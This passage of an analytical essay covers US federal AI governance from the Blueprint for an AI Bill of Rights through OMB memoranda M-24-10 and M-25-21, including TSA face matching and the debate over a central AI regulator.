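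Engler was concerned that OSTP had left the follow-up to individual agencies. He told the panel that if agencies want to act, the policy is probably better, "and if they don't, it doesn't really happen". He saw agencies doing very little on insurance or access to education, and almost nothing on law enforcement. Some agencies also lacked the necessary powers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could act against an employer that used discriminatory hiring software, but not against the company that sold it. Engler still preferred this approach to the European Union's attempt to cover everything from hiring to elevators in a single law, because an agency that knows housing or health care can write rules that suit that field.

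### How federal departments responded

In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) looked for signs that the government had followed the Blueprint. Starting in October 2023, they searched the public records of 15 federal departments for mentions of it and for work that matched its principles.

Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve departments, including those five, had done work since its release that fit at least one of its principles. But much of this work had other likely causes. The health department had published a guide to trustworthy AI in September 2021, a year before the Blueprint. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 to comply with an executive order from Trump's first term. ChatGPT had come out the month before, which gave every department a new reason to think about AI.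 Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's impact on the departments was "limited to non-existent".

The evidence better supports calling the Blueprint's influence "limited" than "non-existent". Lage and colleagues interviewed nobody, and they acknowledged that a department has no reason to cite advice it was free to ignore, so some influence would leave no trace in the records. They also did not systematically cover independent agencies, states or companies. That gap is significant because three of the four federal bodies that issued a joint statement on discrimination by automated systems in April 2023 were outside the 15 departments. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about which departments lagged. Its total leaves three, a footnote names two exceptions, and the conclusion names only Transportation.

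Its most useful finding is probably that departments respond to executive orders. Macgillivray seems to have understood this. In February 2023, Biden ordered agencies to use automated systems in ways that advance equity, and in his speech the next month Macgillivray presented the Blueprint as "a way to get this directive done". The same approach worked better later, when another order led to an OMB memorandum that made some of the Blueprint's ideas binding on agencies.

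### Macgillivray's own positions

Macgillivray made his clearest statements on AI in the State of the Net speech and in remarks on May 9, 2023, at CSIS, another Washington think tank. He was speaking for the administration both times, so he may not have said everything he thought.

At CSIS, Macgillivray said of AI that "to seize its opportunities, we must first mitigate its risks", which he presented as Biden's view, according to MeriTalk. Despite the word "first", he seems to have wanted the government to promote AI and reduce its risks at the same time. In March he had praised a plan by the National AI Initiative Office, which was part of his team, to give more researchers the data and computing power to build cutting-edge AI.

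Macgillivray focused mostly on current risks. In the White House text of his March speech, he mentioned the talk of sentient AI and "future doomsday scenarios about robots taking over the world", then listed harms he said were already happening: AI was unjustly rejecting women's job applications, automated systems were falsely accusing students of cheating, and algorithms were denying Black Americans lifesaving care. These are good reasons to act on present harms, but they don't show how likely the future ones are, and he offered no other evidence on that question. His priorities were close to those of the 2016 report, though that report had at least argued that the same policies would address both present and future risks.

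Macgillivray wanted new AI policy to build on existing regulation. He said at CSIS that the government already had the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He described the "gold standard" as a rule that would outlast changes in technology. He thought the Blueprint met this standard, since it came out before the latest generative AI and its principles still held "really well".

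That is true of the principles. A rejected applicant deserves an explanation whether a formula or a chatbot screened the résumé. The practical steps are harder to apply to general-purpose models. OSTP wanted developers to test a system for its intended use, in conditions like those where people will use it, which is manageable for software that allocates home care. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many unknown to its developer, so most of the testing would fall to customers who know much less about the model.

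Macgillivray wanted Congress to pass a strong federal privacy law. He said it was not enough for companies to disclose what they collect, because "much of that data shouldn't be collected in the first place". His examples included ad platforms that sold access to people with clinical depression, and data brokers that sold the phone identifiers of people who were "actively pregnant". He supported limits on collecting and using browsing history, personal communications, and location, health, genetic and biometric data, with especially strong protection for children.

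He also thought the government needed far more people who understood technology, including social scientists and technology lawyers. He said that "all policy is tech policy" but that the government still had fewer "values-led technologists" than lawyers or economists. He repeatedly interrupted the speech to recruit audience members for the Federal Trade Commission, AI jobs and work on radio spectrum. He mentioned one recent hire, Mulligan, whom he called a leading expert on privacy.

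## Deirdre Mulligan and the rules for federal use of AI

Mulligan said in an interview with ACM (2024), the main professional society for computer scientists, that she studied law to protect civil liberties and became interested in technology as an intern at the American Civil Liberties Union in the early 1990s. She helped start the Center for Democracy and Technology, an internet policy group, and then taught at Berkeley for 23 years, first in the law school and later in the School of Information. She researched privacy and how designers build values into technical systems. In 2019 she and Kenneth Bamberger, a Berkeley law professor, warned that governments risked handing important policy questions to privately developed software.

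Mulligan joined the White House in early 2023 as deputy CTO for policy. She later became principal deputy CTO and director of NAIIO, the office that coordinated federal AI research and policy. The author's note in Mulligan and Bamberger's *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025) dates those two posts to 2023–2024, so she may have left shortly before the administration ended in January 2025.

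### What the 2023 executive order asked for

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, mostly a long list of assignments for federal agencies, on October 30, 2023. The health department had to write a plan for the responsible use of AI, the Justice Department had to examine AI in criminal justice, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had to produce guidance on testing. The Commerce Department used the order to make several companies report on their development of the most powerful models.

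OSTP had a smaller share of the work. It had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous pathogen. OSTP's director became vice chair of a council of agency AI officials, which the OMB director chaired. OMB had to write the rules for the government's own use of AI, in coordination with OSTP. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired a White House council that oversaw all of the work.

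### How OMB's memorandum worked

Shalanda Young, the OMB director, signed *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also known as memorandum M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. The memorandum put its strictest requirements on AI that affects rights or safety (Young, 2024).

AI affects rights if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organization, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to important services. It affects safety if its output leads to an action or decision that could significantly affect people's lives or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

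An agency could try to avoid the first definition by arguing that a human made the real decision. OMB made this harder by listing uses, such as forecasting crime, screening tenants and detecting benefits fraud, that it presumed to qualify if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. An agency's chief AI officer could still take a system out of the category, but only with a written risk assessment and a report to OMB.

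Agencies had to follow these minimum practices by December 1, 2024:

| | AI that affects rights or safety | Extra practices for AI that affects rights |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess the impact; test in real-world conditions; have someone outside the development team review the results | Look for disparities between demographic groups; consult the people affected |
| During use | Monitor performance; review the risks at least once a year; train operators; keep humans in charge of significant decisions; tell the public | Monitor for discrimination; tell people about decisions against them; offer a human appeal and, where practicable, an opt-out |

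An agency was not supposed to use an AI system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Agencies had to test a system even if the vendor kept its code secret, either by querying the system and studying its answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

A chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which was a conflict of interest. As a check, the officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year for a system that could not feasibly meet it. Without a waiver or extension, the agency had to stop using the system until it complied.

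Young's memorandum was binding, unlike the Blueprint, but it covered less. It left out software that only follows rules written by humans, so an agency could use a spreadsheet to allocate housing aid without following any of these practices. It exempted intelligence agencies from the practices and did not cover national security systems. Agencies also did not have to make the practices a condition of federal grants, so a state could buy home care software with federal money without following them.

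OMB was also less demanding about explanations. OSTP had recommended fully transparent models for the most serious decisions. Young accepted that an exact explanation may be technically impossible, and let agencies describe in general terms what data the system used and how it was designed. This made the rule much easier to apply to modern machine learning, but a person who loses a benefit may not learn exactly why.

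### Face matching at the airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a machine called CAT-2 at airport checkpoints to photograph travelers and compare the pictures with those on their IDs. By spring 2024, TSA was using it at more than 80 airports, according to Government Executive (2024).

TSA would start by deciding whether CAT-2 affects rights. There is a good case that it does, because transportation is on OMB's list of important services and the match helps determine whether someone gets through. Because an officer is present, TSA could still have disputed that the match was a principal basis for the decision. But a TSA spokesperson, Alexa Lopez, told the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW that the policy largely codified what TSA already did.

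The impact assessment would state what CAT-2 is for, such as catching people who travel on someone else's ID, and how TSA would measure whether it works. TSA would then test it in conditions like those at a real checkpoint, with ordinary travelers and airport lighting. DHS already required bias testing for face recognition under a September 2023 directive, according to ID Tech Wire, which also reported 99 percent accuracy in identifying travelers at US ports of entry, a rate that means 10,000 errors per million travelers.

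The kind of mistake matters too. If the software fails to match a traveler with her own ID, she has to go through a manual check. If it wrongly matches an impostor, security fails, but the impostor isn't harmed. Patrick Grother, a federal scientist who tests face recognition, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) that rates of wrong matches vary much more between demographic groups than rates of missed matches do. He said most algorithms produce more wrong matches for Asian and African faces than for white ones. At a checkpoint, that is mainly a security problem. When police search a large database for a suspect, the same error can get an innocent person arrested. OMB therefore had good reason to regulate uses of AI rather than the software itself.

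TSA posts signs saying the photo is optional, and it gave OMB examples of how it handles people who opt out. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Hispanic civil rights group, told the commission that many travelers would not feel free to refuse. They have already bought a ticket, and the officials at the checkpoint can disrupt their trip. A sign and a manual alternative would probably satisfy OMB's rule but wouldn't do much to reduce this pressure.

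After introducing CAT-2, TSA would have to keep monitoring it and retest it at least once a year. If a serious risk emerged that TSA could not reduce enough, it would have to stop using the machines.

In December 2024, DHS (2024) published an inventory of 158 active uses of AI, 39 of which it said affected rights or safety. FedScoop reported that DHS's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, said he had personally reviewed and approved each use and had not needed to issue any waivers, and that OMB had granted five short extensions. The deadline evidently made DHS examine its systems, but DHS was judging itself, so it is harder to know how strict the examination was.

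### Mulligan's part in the rules

OMB ran the process that produced the memorandum. It published a draft on November 1, 2023, took comments until December 5, and answered them in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

When Mulligan testified to the civil rights commission on March 8, 2024, three weeks before Young signed the final version, she described the draft as OMB's. She presented a different project as her own team's work: recommending best practices for police technology, including face recognition and predictive algorithms. In May 2022, Biden had ordered OSTP and the Justice and Homeland Security departments to make those recommendations.

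Mulligan led OSTP's technology team while OMB was required to coordinate with OSTP, so she very likely advised on the memorandum. But none of these documents links her to a particular provision, and she and Bamberger write that they do not claim their research "specifically drove" the administration's approach. She is better described as an adviser on the rules and one of their main public advocates than as their author.

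The Blueprint's influence is easier to see. Alondra Nelson, who had led that project, said the administration had "turned that blueprint into a foundation" in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, a statement released by the Center for American Progress. The Blueprint and the OMB guidance both include testing, notice, human appeals and checks for discrimination. Young mentioned the Blueprint by name only as a source of additional, optional practices for agencies.

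### Design, regulation and technologists

Mulligan set out her approach most clearly at the State of the Net conference in February 2024. She said the computer scientists, engineers and social scientists she had worked with believed "we can't just regulate our way through this world" and saw the design of technology as another necessary tool. The prepared text published by the White House is more balanced, calling both design and regulation essential to protecting democratic values and human rights.

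A law against discrimination, for example, gives a rejected applicant grounds to complain, but she may never find out that software was the reason. If the designers make the system keep records and explain its decisions, she has a much better chance of using the law. The law also gives the designers a reason to do this. In her testimony, Mulligan added that deciding when to refuse a technology expresses national values as much as deciding when to use it.

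In the conference speech, she also returned to harms that Macgillivray had described there a year earlier and said the administration had taken "really meaningful steps". Her examples were the health department's planned strategy and advice to employers from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, neither of which was a new binding rule. In 2024, the health department went further and required health care providers and insurers to take "reasonable steps" to find and reduce discrimination caused by their decision tools.

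Mulligan told ACM that her team's core mission was to bring data scientists and technologists into the highest levels of policymaking, partly because they can explain when technology won't solve a problem. She encouraged technologists to spend a sabbatical or fellowship in government. The administration's hiring drive had brought in more than 200 people by the end of July 2024, according to Mulligan and Bamberger.

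Mulligan was skeptical of privacy laws that rely mainly on people controlling their own data. Companies can infer sensitive facts about people from what their friends have shared, so people can lose their privacy even if they guard their own data carefully. Macgillivray had also wanted to go beyond disclosure, and the risk of such inferences is probably the best argument for his proposed limits on collection.

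### Governance-by-design

Mulligan and Bamberger call the deliberate use of technology to put values or policies into effect "governance-by-design." They don't think this is always good, because an engineer or vendor can settle a political question in the code without the public noticing that anyone made a choice.

One of their examples is the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics. The usual definition compares two datasets that differ by one person. For any published result, the probability of getting it from one dataset can be at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other. That factor is only about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so the result reveals very little about the person, but it rises to about 20 when ε is 3. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which can make the figures for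 a small town unreliable.

Somebody has to choose ε, but no formula can determine how much accuracy a town should give up for its residents' privacy. The Census Bureau published demonstration data from different versions of its system so that people who relied on the figures could see how each choice would affect them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make value choices visible in this way and, where possible, keep them open to change.

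They see OMB's memorandum as another example. Impact assessments and public inventories reveal choices that would otherwise stay hidden, and consultation gives the people affected a chance to object. They also acknowledge a warning from the legal scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman that assessments can become box-ticking. That danger is greatest when an agency assesses itself, as DHS does.

### The dispute over a central AI regulator

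Mulligan and Bamberger would rather strengthen existing agencies than create a single AI regulator, a position close to the 2016 report's. They argue that AI isn't an industry the way aviation is. A hospital, a bank and a school may use similar software, but different laws protect the people affected, and the agencies that enforce those laws know their fields. A company might also use a general AI rule to avoid a stricter rule for health care or lending.

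Their other main concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. A central AI agency would deal constantly with a few very rich companies that often want the same things. An agency that regulates many industries is harder for any one of them to dominate.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a central agency to license the most capable AI systems and withdraw licenses from developers that broke safety standards. In January 2024, four senators from both parties called for a new agency to oversee digital markets, including AI. They argued that dividing oversight among several agencies would leave gaps for very large companies to exploit.

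The best argument for a central regulator is that some dangers come from the model itself, before anyone puts it to a particular use. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid is dangerous once the wrong person gets it. No housing or education regulator has the authority to stop a company from releasing such a model. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, nobody can take them back. Regulating these models also requires specialists who can test the most advanced ones, and there are too few for every agency to have its own team.

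Members of Congress made three major proposals in 2026, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block models but would not set binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

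Mulligan and Bamberger see the AI Safety Institute as a partial answer to the shortage of specialists. The Biden administration created it to test advanced models and share its expertise with other agencies. But it relied on voluntary agreements for access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it could not block a release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and narrowed its work.

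Mulligan and Bamberger's case is convincing for software that allocates home care or screens job applicants, where the harm depends heavily on the setting and a regulator already exists, but it is much weaker for frontier models. The Biden administration required developers to report on their most powerful models, rather than relying only on agencies that oversee particular fields. Mulligan and Bamberger leave that policy out of their main analysis, though it is some of the best evidence against using one approach for everything. A central regulator could decide whether a model is safe to release, and the health department could still decide how hospitals may use it.

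### What survived the change of president

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not automatically cancel OMB's memorandum, which Just Security said remained in force "at least for now". OMB replaced it with memorandum M-25-21 on April 3, the date given in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025).

The new memorandum combines the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies still have to test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and allow for human intervention, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that they also have to offer remedies or appeals and stop using systems that don't comply. Brookings treats publishing waivers as new, but Young had already required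 agencies to publish a summary of each one.

The minimum practices no longer include separate duties to look for disparities between demographic groups or to offer an opt-out. OMB also dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from its list of examples. Small, temporary pilot programs now only have to follow the practices "where practicable", according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Chief AI officers kept their roles, but a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk now describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

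So much survived partly because the rules didn't depend on Biden's order alone. Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 that called for OMB guidance on AI, and Trump had signed his own order on trustworthy government AI in December 2020. A future president could weaken the practices further, but would find it harder to drop rules for federal use of AI altogether.

Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their high-impact systems into compliance. The minimum practices apply only to systems that agencies classify as high-impact. FedScoop reported that DHS downgraded some of its AI uses without giving a written justification. The department upgraded only one, a TSA screening tool called Answer Engine.
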